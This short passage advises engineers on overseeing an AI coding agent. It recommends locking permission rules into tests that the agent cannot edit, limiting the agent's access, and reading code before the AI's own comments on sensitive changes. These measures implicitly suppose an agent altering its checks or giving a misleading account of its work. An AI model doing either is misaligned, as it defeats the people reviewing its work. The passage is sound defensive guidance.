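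Experienced engineers can use noisier tools, such as an audit that produces 77 reports, about half of them real. They can write down the permission rules, turn them into tests that the agent can't edit, and restrict the agent's access so fewer actions need their approval. On sensitive changes, they should read the code before reading the AI's comments. For a corrected spelling mistake on a help page, an AI review and passing tests are probably enough, leaving the engineer more time for the profile page.
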